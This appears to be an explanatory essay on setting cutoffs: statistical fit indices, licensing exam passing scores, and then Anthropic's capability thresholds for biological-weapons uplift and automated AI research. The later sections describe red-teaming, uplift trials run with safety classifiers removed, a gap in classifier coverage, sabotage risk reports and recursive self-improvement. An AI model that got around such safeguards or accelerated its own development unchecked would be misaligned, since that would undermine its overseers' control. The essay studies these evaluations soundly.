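The US Institute of Education Sciences awarded $557,555 to develop the dynamic method between June 2022 and May 2026, according to its *Extending Dynamic Fit Index Cutoffs for Latent Variable Models* (2022). The plans included software for categorical answers and for comparing groups. *Dynamic Measurement Invariance Cutoffs for Two-Group Fit Index Differences* addresses group comparisons, which check whether a questionnaire works the same way in different groups. Researchers had also been relying on fixed cutoffs for these checks, and those cutoffs generalize poorly.

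Applied researchers have started to use these methods, but there is no good count of how many. *Construct validation of HER-WELL*, an August 2026 study of a wellness questionnaire for women, did not rely on fixed cutoffs alone and reviewed several tailored alternatives. Groskurth and colleagues wrote in 2025 that tailored cutoffs were "not yet widely used," and in November 2026 Liu and colleagues still described the 1999 benchmarks as the default in applied work. In 2022, when the dynamic method was already available, researchers cited Hu and Bentler's article more than 13,000 times.

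## How passing scores for licensing exams are set and defended

The passing score of a licensing exam rests openly on human judgment. A simulation can show what CFI a missing path produces, but people have to decide how much a new doctor needs to know, and their decision affects both patients and candidates. In the United States, physicians seeking a state license take the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), a series of tests called Steps. Candidates need 196 on a three-digit scale to pass Step 1 and, since July 2025, 218 to pass Step 2 Clinical Knowledge.

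Most licensing programs start by asking a panel of experts to judge the exam's questions. Margolis, Lipner and Buckendahl (2025), in *Assessment for Licensing and Certification*, report that panels most often use the Angoff method or a variation of it.

### The Angoff method

The Angoff method is named after William Angoff, who described it in 1971 and credited Ledyard Tucker with the idea. Each judge imagines a minimally competent candidate, someone who only just deserves to pass, and estimates the probability that this person would answer each question correctly. According to Ricker, judges are usually told to picture 100 such candidates and estimate how many would get the question right. For a question with four options, the estimate should normally be at least .25, because a candidate could guess.

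Here are three judges' estimates for five questions:

| Question | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .90 | .85 | .90 |
| 2 | .70 | .60 | .80 |
| 3 | .60 | .50 | .50 |
| 4 | .80 | .75 | .70 |
| 5 | .40 | .30 | .45 |
| Sum | 3.40 | 3.00 | 3.35 |

Each sum is the score one judge expects from the borderline candidate. The three sums average 3.25 out of 5, or 65%. If the judges gave similar estimates for the rest of a 100-question exam, the passing score would be 65.

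A panel that used the median of the three sums would get 67 instead. Zieky and Perie, in *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*, consider both acceptable. The mean uses all the information but gives one extreme judge a lot of influence, while the median does not reflect how far apart the other judges are. They cite research suggesting 10 to 15 judges per panel.

### Discussion rounds and pass rates

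Zieky and Perie recommend that judges announce their first estimates and compare them. If the estimates for a question are within about 10 percentage points of each other, the panel moves on to the next question. The estimates for question 2 above range from .60 to .80, so one judge from each end of the range would explain their estimate. All the judges may then revise their estimates, but they don't have to agree. Discussion can correct a judge who misread a question, but it can also lead judges to defer to a confident colleague, so closer agreement in the second round is weak evidence that the panel is right.

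Organizers then commonly show the judges how real candidates did on each question and what share would pass at the panel's provisional score, and ask them to estimate again. Margolis and colleagues explain that judges need this help because those who got their licenses long ago may expect too much of a beginner, and others may not realize how hard candidates prepare. Some panels also use the Hofstee method, in which judges state the lowest and highest failure rates and passing scores they would accept.

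A panel's task is to decide what safe practice requires, and looking at pass rates can distract it from that. If 40% of candidates would fail, the panel may have overestimated the borderline candidate, or 40% may really be unprepared, and the panel can't tell which from the failure rate alone. Zieky and Perie still defend using pass rates, because they think expectations always depend partly on what people can do. They point out that nobody would require students to run a mile in three minutes.

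The judges may also have a stake in the passing score. Experienced practitioners can benefit from a high score that keeps out competitors, whereas educators may want a low one because their programs look better when more graduates pass. Margolis and colleagues cite a recommendation to include equal numbers of experienced practitioners, recently licensed practitioners and educators on the panel. The policymakers responsible for the exam can change the panel's provisional score.

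### Keeping the standard constant when the questions change

Exam programs keep replacing questions, partly because candidates remember and share them. If the new questions are harder, a passing score of 65 becomes a stricter standard. Equating is a statistical adjustment that makes scores on different versions of a test comparable, often by repeating some questions from the earlier version.

Suppose the passing score on a 100-question exam was 65 last year, when candidates averaged 75. This year's candidates averaged 72 on a new version that shares 20 questions with the old one. If both groups averaged 15 on the shared questions, they are probably about equally able, and the new version is probably about 3 points harder. A score of 62 on it then represents the same standard as 65 on the old version, provided the difference is similar near the passing score. If this year's group averaged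 only 14.4 on the shared questions, weaker candidates could account for the whole decline, and the passing score should stay at 65.

Equating fails if the shared questions leak. This year's candidates would do unusually well on them and seem more able than they are. The new questions would then seem harder than they are, and the program would lower the passing score by mistake. Small programs can also have too few candidates for precise comparisons. Margolis and colleagues note that some specialties have fewer than 50 a year.

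Licensing programs usually convert the number of correct answers to a scale on which a given score represents the same ability on every version of the exam. A program that raises the passing score on this scale requires candidates to show more ability, however hard that year's questions are.

### Errors near the passing score

A candidate's score depends partly on luck, such as which questions come up and which guesses turn out right. The candidate's true score is the average they would get over many equivalent exams if their ability stayed the same, and the standard error of measurement is how much their scores typically vary around that average. Suppose the standard error is 3 points, the errors are normally distributed, and a candidate needs a true score of 65 to practice safely.

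With a passing score of 65, a candidate whose true score is 62 has about a 16% chance of passing. Raising the passing score to 71 cuts that chance to about 0.1%, but a qualified candidate with a true score of 68 then fails 84% of the time instead of 16%.

How many people each error affects depends on how many candidates are near the cutoff. If true scores average 75 with a standard deviation of 8, these are the approximate results for 10,000 candidates:

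| Passing score | Unqualified candidates who pass | Qualified candidates who fail |
|---|---|---|
| 65 | 200 | 360 |
| 68 | 45 | 1,050 |
| 71 | 5 | 2,150 |

Raising the passing score by three points prevents more than 150 false passes and causes about 700 false failures. Raising it by another three points prevents only about 40 more false passes and causes about 1,100 more false failures.

Whether a margin is justified depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Zieky and Perie consider it clearly worse to pass an airline pilot who should fail than to fail one who should pass. Margolis and colleagues say that passing unqualified people can be deadly in health care, but that failing qualified people may leave the public with too few practitioners. A board can't find and correct individual mistakes later, because it doesn't know which candidates near the cutoff it has misclassified.

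Retakes weaken the protection. With a passing score of 65, the candidate whose true score is 62 has about a 40% chance of passing at least once in three attempts, if luck on each attempt is independent. A longer exam is the better remedy where a program has the resources for it. Four times as many questions of the same quality would halve the standard error in percentage terms and roughly halve both kinds of mistake.

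### What a program has to document and argue

Three American organizations, for educational research, psychology and educational measurement, jointly publish the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. *Module 22 Standard setting II Contemporary Methods* (2025), a teaching text from the measurement organization, NCME, quotes the 1999 edition, which says testing programs should clearly document the reasons and procedures behind a cutoff. If the judges interacted, the program should describe how they may have influenced one another. It should also report the standard error near the cutoff and estimate the percentage of candidates who would get the same result if they took the test twice.

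The last two figures can give very different impressions. In the example with a passing score of 65, about 92% of the 10,000 candidates would get the same result on two versions of the exam. But most candidates are far from the cutoff, and one with a true score of exactly 65 would get the same result only half the time. Margolis and colleagues prefer the overall percentage for explaining an exam to nonspecialists, but readers learn little from it about the candidates most likely to dispute their results.

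The 2014 edition, which AERA and NCME are revising with the American Psychological Association, treats consistent decisions about whom to certify as "of primary importance." Zieky and Perie recommend that programs record the judges' qualifications and training, their ratings from every round, the data they saw, and the reasons for any later adjustment. They advise programs to assume that someone will have to reconstruct and defend the whole process after the participants have forgotten it.

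Good records show what a program did, but not that its passing score is right. Michael Kane, a measurement theorist, distinguished the performance standard, which is the level of competence candidates need, from the passing score, which is the point on the scale meant to represent that level. A program has to defend both, so it needs one argument that the level is appropriate for the purpose and another that the score corresponds to that level.

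A panel setting a passing score may describe a competent new doctor sensibly but overestimate how many questions that doctor would answer correctly. It may also estimate accurately but include knowledge in its description that new doctors rarely use. Kane looked for three kinds of support for a passing score: a sound procedure, consistent results within the study, and agreement with outside evidence, such as the result of another method.

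### Are passing scores arbitrary?

The best-known attack on such standards is "Standards and Criteria," a 1978 journal article by the education researcher Gene Glass. In a monograph with the same title, Glass (1976) had already called minimal competence "bad logic and even worse psychology." Glass argued that skill is continuous and that no point on the continuum separates people who can do a job from people who can't. Whatever minimum typing speed is set for secretaries, some slower typists will be successful in the job. Toxicologists had abandoned a similar idea, the "minimal lethal dose," because no dose kills nearly all the animals of a species while a slightly smaller one kills none.

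Glass also had evidence that different methods produce different passing scores. In a 1976 study by Andrews and Hecht, the same eight judges used two methods to set a passing score for a 180-question certification exam. In Ebel's method, judges sort questions by difficulty and importance and estimate a success rate for each group of questions. This produced a passing score of 69%. In Nedelsky's method, judges cross out the wrong answers a borderline candidate would recognize and assume the candidate guesses at random among the rest. This produced a passing score of only 46%.

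Glass estimated that 7% of candidates would pass under the first standard and 63% under the second. The estimate assumes an average score of 50%, which seems low for people who have trained for an exam. But with an average of 70% and the same spread, the pass rates would be about 53% and 97%, which still differ by about 44 percentage points.

Part of the gap may come from the arithmetic of Nedelsky's method, which allows only estimates of .25, .33, .50 and 1 on a question with four options. A judge who thinks a borderline candidate has an 80% chance of answering correctly has to choose between .50 and 1. This limitation is a reason to prefer some methods to others, but it doesn't show that any of them finds the right score.

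James Popham replied in 1978 that a standard can be arbitrary in the sense that it depends on judgment without being capricious. Ronald Hambleton also accepted that year that judgment was unavoidable, and he defended cutoffs for decisions in teaching. This distinction answers the charge that all standards are thoughtless. It is less effective against the Andrews and Hecht result, because those judges followed two deliberate procedures and still produced standards 23 points apart.

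The Angoff method has similar weaknesses. *Intra standard setter inconsistency in the Angoff method* cites research in which trained judges could not competently estimate how hard questions were, and a complaint that they were "pulling the probabilities from thin air." Zieky and Perie concede that equally qualified panels are likely to set different cutoffs and that no true cutoff exists.

Averaging judges' totals reduces the disagreement between panels that use the same method. If individual totals have a standard deviation of about 4.4 points, as in the example with three judges, two independent panels of 12 would usually set passing scores within about 3.5 points of each other. Larger panels would disagree less, but panels of any size would keep an error that all their judges share, such as expecting too much of beginners.

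Glass wanted to judge whether performance was improving or declining rather than set absolute standards. That can work for a school system, but a licensing board must decide about each person individually. Glass also acknowledged that someone would still have to choose how much decline to tolerate.

Glass describes a Florida school district that in 1975 replaced an IQ cutoff for special education with a definition that combined several cutoffs. So many students suddenly moved to regular classes that the first month of school was chaotic, and the administration restored the old rule. Glass thought the district should have made a small change and watched the effects before going further.

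### How the USMLE reviews its standards

The USMLE program typically conducts a comprehensive review of each Step's passing standard every three to four years (USMLE, 2024). The decision whether to change the standard belongs to a committee that includes practicing physicians, medical school faculty, residents, people with experience on state medical boards, and members of the public.

In December 2024, the committee reviewed the Step 1 passing standard using recommendations from panels of independent physicians and educators that had met in September and October. It also considered trends in performance, how the precision of scores affects who passes, and surveys of licensing officials, residency directors, faculty and examinees. The committee kept the standard at 196. It had raised the standard from 194 three years earlier, a change announced in USMLE's *Change to Step 1 Passing Standard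 begins January 26, 2022* (2021).

The latest change raised the Step 2 CK passing standard from 214 to 218 about two weeks after it was announced, according to USMLE's *Change to Step 2 CK Passing Standard Begins July 1, 2025* (2025). The evidence listed for the Step 1 review covers the judges' procedure and the precision of the scores well. It does not include how doctors who barely passed later treated their patients, which would test more directly whether the standard protects the public.

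## Anthropic's biological weapons threshold

A licensing board can test candidates on questions relevant to the job. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, has to judge whether a model could help someone with ordinary scientific training make and use a biological weapon, but it can't test this directly. Its first policy, in 2023, relied on tests chosen in advance. By May 2025, Anthropic was strengthening its safeguards without knowing whether its newest model had reached the threshold.

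### What the threshold describes

Anthropic has a novice threshold for known weapons and a higher threshold for novel weapons that only well-funded teams could develop. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), an AI model reached the novice threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

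In an appendix, Anthropic asks how much more imagined attackers could achieve with full access to the model than with the online resources of 2023. The attackers have funding and up to a year, but no specialized expertise at the start. Fixing the baseline at 2023 keeps the threshold from rising as AI help becomes part of what anyone can find online. Anthropic concedes that the comparison is hard to make in practice.

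Anthropic did not define "significantly" with a number. It wrote that it was unsure how to choose a specific threshold, and instead kept a confidential list of abilities that would call for stronger safeguards. It planned to share the list with government AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum. Keeping the list secret is reasonable because it could guide an attacker, but it means the public cannot check a model against it.

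Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers only chemical and biological weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages." In its February *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic explains that knowledge can speed up work on these weapons much more than work on radiological and nuclear weapons, where the main obstacle is getting the materials.

### What each kind of test can show

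The February report compares models under Anthropic's baseline safeguards with models under its stronger ones. Where Anthropic had not tested a particular model, it used the result of a similar one:

| Test | Baseline safeguards | Stronger safeguards | Point of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology questions with images | 40% | 48% | Human experts: 22% |
| A long virology task | .64 | .91 | Alert threshold: .80 |
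| Novices' plans, relative to a group without AI | 1.70 times | 2.53 times | Alert threshold: 2.8 times |

Knowledge questions are quick and inexpensive to run. If evaluators have brought out a model's best performance, a low score is good evidence that the model can't help much. A high score is weaker evidence of danger, because a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. All the models beat the human experts on the virology questions, including those Anthropic considered safe under baseline safeguards, so Anthropic reports these scores only to track the trend.

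In expert red-teaming, specialists question a model at length and judge how much it would help an attacker. Staff from the consulting firm Deloitte spent three days doing this with Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025. They found that the model substantially increased the risk at some stages but made critical errors that would stop many attackers. Experts can notice a fatal mistake that a set of test questions would not reveal, but another panel might judge the same conversations differently, as panels setting exam standards do.

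A trial with novices matches the threshold's wording most closely. Anthropic gave participants two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Deloitte graded the plans. People using Opus 4 averaged 63% and the internet-only group averaged 25%, but every plan contained critical failures.

Anthropic's alert threshold of 2.8 times the control score works out to a score of 70%. The company reports Opus 4's score as 63% plus or minus 13 points. If that is a margin of error, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 2 to 3, even if the control score is exact. The trial therefore couldn't show whether the model was above or below the threshold. For Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model, the same calculation gives a ratio of at most about 2.1, clearly below the threshold.

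The ratio also depends on the control group's score. If the people without AI had scored 40%, a score of 63% would have been an uplift of only 1.6. If they had scored above about 36%, no AI model could have reached 2.8, because nobody can score more than 100%. The figure of 2.8 might therefore not suit a trial with an easier task or better-educated participants.

Anthropic didn't repeat the trial for Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model in February 2026. Since Opus 4, it has applied the stronger safeguards to every model of similar or greater general ability, and has reserved these expensive trials for weaker models that might not need the safeguards. This spends money where the result could change a decision, but the public gets no measurement for the models most likely to be dangerous.

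### Why Anthropic gave up fixed tests

The 2023 policy required a sixfold safety buffer between a tested model and the threshold. Anthropic measured the buffer in effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in algorithms.

In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the prespecified tests with an affirmative case, an argument that a model is far enough below the threshold. The company has to identify the most likely ways people could use the model to cause harm, and provide strong test evidence that the model lacks the necessary skills. It also has to show that its researchers, given a realistic attacker's resources, couldn't get useful help from the model, and informally forecast how the results might change before the next round of testing. The chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the case is good enough.

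Anthropic explained that tests chosen in advance might miss new risks or set off an alarm well before a model was dangerous. It also said its most accurate tests changed so often that asking the board to approve each one was impractical. It dropped the sixfold buffer because the science of evaluation was too immature to show how large a buffer should be.

Anthropic's (2026) page tracking changes to the policy also includes its 2024 review of how well it had followed the old rules. In one area, Anthropic had relied on observations and rough predictions instead of designing its tests to establish the sixfold buffer. The review lists other lapses, including a round of tests that finished three days late. Anthropic judged that all the lapses posed minimal risk.

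The company thus abandoned a requirement that it had already failed to meet. Anthropic had no reliable way to measure its buffer, so keeping the number would have suggested a precision that the tests didn't have. A skeptic might compare Anthropic with a researcher who loosens a fit-index cutoff after missing it, but that researcher has a usable measurement and dislikes the result.

Under the 2024 policy, if Anthropic couldn't show that a model was far enough below the threshold, it would "act as though the model has surpassed" the threshold. As in equivalence testing, a model doesn't pass if the evidence is inconclusive, but Anthropic hasn't set a number for "far enough."

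### Stronger safeguards without a finding

Anthropic applied this rule in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). In the announcement, Anthropic called the decision "precautionary and provisional." It had not determined that Opus 4 had passed the novice threshold, but it could not clearly rule this out as it had for every earlier model. It concluded that Sonnet 4 did not need the same safeguards.

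The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that check users' requests and the model's answers and block a narrow range of dangerous information. Anthropic also used more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights, including limits on how fast data could leave its systems. It acknowledged that the classifiers would sometimes block legitimate questions, and said it might remove or adjust the protections if it found after further study that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

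Preparing early made it easier for Anthropic to be cautious. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had started building the safeguards while its latest model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, still didn't need them. A company that starts only after a test indicates that safeguards are needed has to delay the release or argue that the result is a false positive.

Earlier that month, Anthropic had also narrowed the security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. It argued that novices were more likely to get dangerous help by bypassing the safeguards than from stolen weights, and that few employees could steal the weights. That may be right, but relaxing a standard just before having to meet it invites suspicion.

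The safeguards also had a large gap, where Anthropic's cautious decision about the threshold gave no protection. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers did not run on conversations with the company's contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic disclosed this in its August 2026 risk report and, according to the investment platform Webull, said it had fixed the problem and found no evidence of misuse.

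Other companies made similar decisions. Bengio and colleagues report that several released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because testing couldn't rule out meaningful help to novices. In July, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer, as having "High" biological capability without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. In August, Google DeepMind released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think with extra safeguards after the model reached the alert threshold for help with such weapons.

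All three companies acted before they had proof, but their rules led them to describe the uncertainty differently. Google's policy separates the alert from the capability threshold, so the company could report an alert without saying that the model had the dangerous ability. OpenAI and Anthropic had to treat a model as though it had reached a threshold while explaining that it might not have. The companies didn't use a common test, so their decisions can't show which model was the most dangerous or which company was the most cautious.

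### The "zone of ambiguity" and the laboratory trial

Nine months after the release of Opus 4, Anthropic still had not settled whether its models met the novice threshold. In the February 2026 post explaining why it was ending its unilateral commitments to pause, Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity." Its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low, but those tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. In a risk report published at the same time, Anthropic wrote that its models under ASL-3 safeguards "potentially do meet" the novice threshold.

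The report gives three reasons for the uncertainty. Anthropic doesn't know how skilled real attackers would be. Experts disagree about how much depends on tacit knowledge, which is practical skill learned by doing. And evaluators have to use safe tasks as stand-ins for the dangerous ones. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would help persuade governments and other companies to act, but saying that it may have crossed one was a weak argument for action.

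Anthropic had supported a large trial in a physical laboratory to get better evidence, but it called those results ambiguous too. It didn't name the trial, which was most likely the one reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The Frontier Model Forum helped fund that study, and the paper's acknowledgments include several Anthropic employees.

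Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without their safety classifiers. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five harmless laboratory tasks, working alone and without instruction. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each participant was in.

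The main outcome was completing three core tasks. Four people with AI completed them (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The difference is far too small to suggest that AI made people worse, but the trial was too small to rule out a sizable benefit. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62.

Other results favored AI slightly. On the core task that participants completed most often, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also did better at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. In an analysis planned after the results were in, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

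The trial had so little power because the work was harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. With a base rate of only 6.6%, a trial would need roughly 250 people per group, over three times as many as this one had, for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling. Treating the result as proof that AI doesn't help would be falsely reassuring.

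The upper limit of 2.62 is below Anthropic's alert threshold of 2.8, but this does not show that the models were safe. Anthropic's ratio compares average scores on written plans, while the 2.62 figure comes from comparing chances of success in a laboratory. A modest increase in the number of people who can complete a dangerous project could matter more than a large improvement in the average plan.

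The setup also differed from the attack that the threshold describes, in ways that both disadvantaged and helped the participants. They had 156 hours, while Anthropic imagines an attacker with up to a year. Many made limited use of the AI models, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to one. But participants had an equipped laboratory and most of the materials, and they didn't have to combine the tasks into one project.

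A trial of computer-based biology tasks had a very different result. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. On three of the four task sets with expert results, novices with AI outperformed experts who had only the internet. The AI models alone often did better than the novices who used them.

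Both findings can be right, because AI models may be very good at answering questions about biology but much less useful to someone who has never done laboratory work. In the laboratory trial, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Anyone who used only a test like Zhang's would probably overestimate how much AI helped novices in a laboratory in 2025.

Newer models had been released by the time the results were available. Participants got access to OpenAI's GPT-5 about two weeks before the trial ended, and to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 four days before. When Hong and colleagues published their paper in February 2026, Anthropic's best model was Opus 4.6. A larger and longer trial would give a more precise answer, but the models it tested would be even further out of date.

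### Rewording the threshold for novel weapons

Anthropic has changed its description of the higher threshold more than once. In 2025, it covered AI systems that could substantially improve the weapons programs of moderately resourced states. By February 2026, it covered systems that could "significantly help" attackers, such as moderately funded teams with expert support, make novel weapons that could cause far more harm than COVID-19.

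In May 2026, Anthropic changed both the kind of help a model must provide and the scale of harm that must be possible to meet its biological weapons threshold. The model now has to "functionally substitute" for the scarce experts whose absence is the main barrier to such weapons. The policy's example is a team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading programs. The threshold is met if the model would let this team do work that, with only the AI of 2023, would have required recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred of the world's leading specialists. The potential harm must be comparable to or worse than that of COVID-19.

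Anthropic said the revision would "better track the threat model of concern." The new wording is more specific, since evaluators can at least ask what a leading specialist would contribute and whether the model can supply it. It is stricter in some cases and looser in others. A model that doubled the speed of an expert team without replacing any specialist could count as significant help under the old threshold, but it wouldn't meet the new one. The new threshold does cover a model that could replace a specialist on a weapon about as harmful as COVID-19, which the old one excluded.

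The evidence is still hard to connect to either version. In February, Opus 4.6 scored far above biologists with PhDs on questions about creative biology, but Anthropic called this a weak signal because it didn't know which score would correspond to the threshold. In another test, trained biologists used a model to write detailed technical plans. Anthropic would count an average of at least 1.8 critical failures per plan as evidence that the model lacked the dangerous ability, and the average was 5.6. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, but described the risk as low "with substantial uncertainty."

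The website gentic.news reports that Anthropic later judged Claude Mythos 5 to have met the novice threshold but not the one for novel weapons, and added protections for both. It argues that hard-to-measure thresholds make a finding of "not crossed" more likely, and that intermediate warning levels would encourage caution. The 2024 rule of acting as though a model had passed the threshold was one answer to this bias. The 2026 policy calls for strong arguments for safety but no longer contains that rule.

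### Can outsiders check the decision?

The case for adding safeguards under uncertainty depends on how the harm from omitting necessary safeguards compares with the cost of adding unnecessary ones. Suppose a company believes there is a probability p that a model has the dangerous ability. Safeguards would cost C, and lacking them if the model has the ability would cause an expected loss of L. If the safeguards work, they are worth adding whenever p is greater than C/L. If L is 100 times C, a probability of just over 1% is enough to justify adding them without waiting for proof.

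Anthropic says the ASL-3 safeguards came at a reasonable cost, which supports its decision in 2025. The argument is weaker for novel weapons. The company warns that blocking every relevant use could seriously harm beneficial biological research, and that one company may be unable to achieve some of the safeguards it once planned for higher levels. Bengio and colleagues call the general problem an "evidence dilemma" because acting early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting can leave people unprotected.

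Outsiders complain instead that if Anthropic can add safeguards without finding that a model has crossed a threshold, it can also decline to add them without anyone being able to prove it wrong. A commenter on the 2025 forum post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* couldn't tell how a model that had reached ASL-3 differed from one that Anthropic was treating as if it had. The safeguards may be the same in both cases, but Anthropic makes a claim that others can test only when it finds that a model has crossed the threshold.

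A fixed test would be easier to check, but the result would depend heavily on which test Anthropic chose. A rule based on beating human experts at virology questions would have required stronger safeguards even for Claude Sonnet 3.7, which raised novices' planning scores by a factor of only 1.53. A rule based on the planning trial's alert threshold of 2.8 would have cleared Opus 4. The long virology task would have triggered an alert for Opus 4.6. At least one of these decisions would have been wrong, even though anyone could have verified them.

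Anthropic published the results next to the alert thresholds in February 2026, so readers can see this disagreement, but they can't check from this how well Anthropic ran the tests or what it left out. thezvi (2026) complains in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a blog commentary on the August report, that Anthropic sometimes concedes an objection without changing its conclusion.

Outside reviewers can examine such reasoning without a fixed test if they have enough access. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers a different part of the February report, the reviewers saw five passages left out of the public version and a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and got answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic's policy doesn't guarantee a similar review of the company's biological findings. It requires outside review only when a heavily redacted report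 covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees parts of the policy, asks for it.

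## Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research

Anthropic added a threshold for automated AI research in October 2024, redefined it four times, and declared it met in November 2026. The worry is that AI models will do so much of the work of building better models that progress speeds up. Other dangerous abilities could then arrive before anyone had tests and safeguards ready. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy.

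### Five versions in less than two years

| Date | What would count as crossing | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model can significantly advance AI development | Rapid advances could outpace Anthropic's ability to evaluate risks |
| March 2025 | Lower level: a model can fully automate entry-level AI research. Higher level: it can dramatically speed up effective scaling | To specify the safeguards for each level |
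| February 2026 | AI compresses two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Part of a complete rewrite of the policy |
| April 2026 | AI capabilities overall improve at double the earlier rate | Readers could take the February wording to mean doubling researchers' productivity |
| July 2026 | Progress is double what it would be without AI's help, and also double the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much | Steady or slowing progress might otherwise have counted as a crossing |

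The 2024 version partly replaced an older threshold for models that could copy themselves and keep running without human help. Anthropic had decided that this ability, at the level it first considered, didn't require ASL-3 safeguards, and turned the older threshold into a checkpoint that prompts more testing.

In the 2025 version, "effective scaling" means growth in effective compute, which combines computing power with better algorithms. Only the lower of the two levels, AI R&D-4, mattered in practice. If a model reached it, Anthropic would have to write an affirmative case identifying the main risks from a model with its own goals and explaining how the company had reduced them.

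The current policy omits the entry-level test, and no changelog entry after February 2026 mentions removing it, so Anthropic evidently dropped it in the February rewrite. One way to meet the threshold in the July text does depend on what a model can do, but it is far more demanding. The model would have to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.

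The other route requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of progress. It must also be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the increase, and continuing the trend must seem likely to bring even more acceleration. The threshold nominally covers other fields, such as energy, robotics and weapons development, but for now Anthropic evaluates only AI research.

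### What doubled progress means

Anthropic explains doubling with an example. Suppose that in a normal year, companies use three times as much computing power as the year before, and better algorithms make each unit of it three times as effective. Effective compute then grows 9-fold (3 × 3). Two normal years would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so progress has doubled if one year brings that much.

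Because these gains multiply instead of adding up, an acceleration of f turns a normal one-year gain of 9 into a gain of 9 to the power f. An 18-fold gain therefore corresponds to an f of only about 1.3, even though it is twice the normal gain.

The threshold depends on the cause of the growth as well as its size. If companies bought 27 times as much computing power in a year and algorithms improved threefold as usual, effective compute would also grow 81-fold. But this growth would not meet the threshold, because AI would have contributed nothing extra.

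The July revision excludes cases where AI only offsets a slowdown. Suppose progress was ninefold a year before AI helped much, but good ideas then became harder to find, so that people working alone would now manage only a threefold gain. With AI's help they still reach ninefold. AI has doubled the rate of progress they would otherwise have, since a ninefold gain equals two successive threefold gains, but progress is no faster than before. This doesn't count under the July wording, because progress would have to reach 81-fold a year to be double the earlier rate. Anthropic argues that such a trend might simply continue, whereas it wants the threshold to catch "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement." It also concedes that this onset has been hard to define in a workable way.

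### How ruling it out became harder

On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4, but acknowledged that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like." It had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and it published the one for Opus 4.6 that day. The report partly overlapped with the affirmative case that Anthropic would have had to make if the model had crossed the threshold. As with its biological safeguards in 2025, Anthropic did some of the work that crossing a threshold would require without settling whether the model had crossed it.

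Two weeks later, Anthropic published the rewritten policy and a risk report, in which it argued that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and found the evidence inadequate. Much of the evidence came from a survey of how employees used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. It also pointed out that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR still agreed with the conclusion, but based its agreement on evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests.

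By August, the dispute was about whether acceleration had reached a factor of 2. In the public version of its next risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its work considerably, but put the speedup at less than 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite, with a central estimate just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

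The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number. "Less than 2" was a correct description of the estimate, but readers could not tell from it how close Anthropic was to the threshold. A researcher who reports a CFI of .949 only as "below .95" leaves out the same information.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned toward thinking the models had not.

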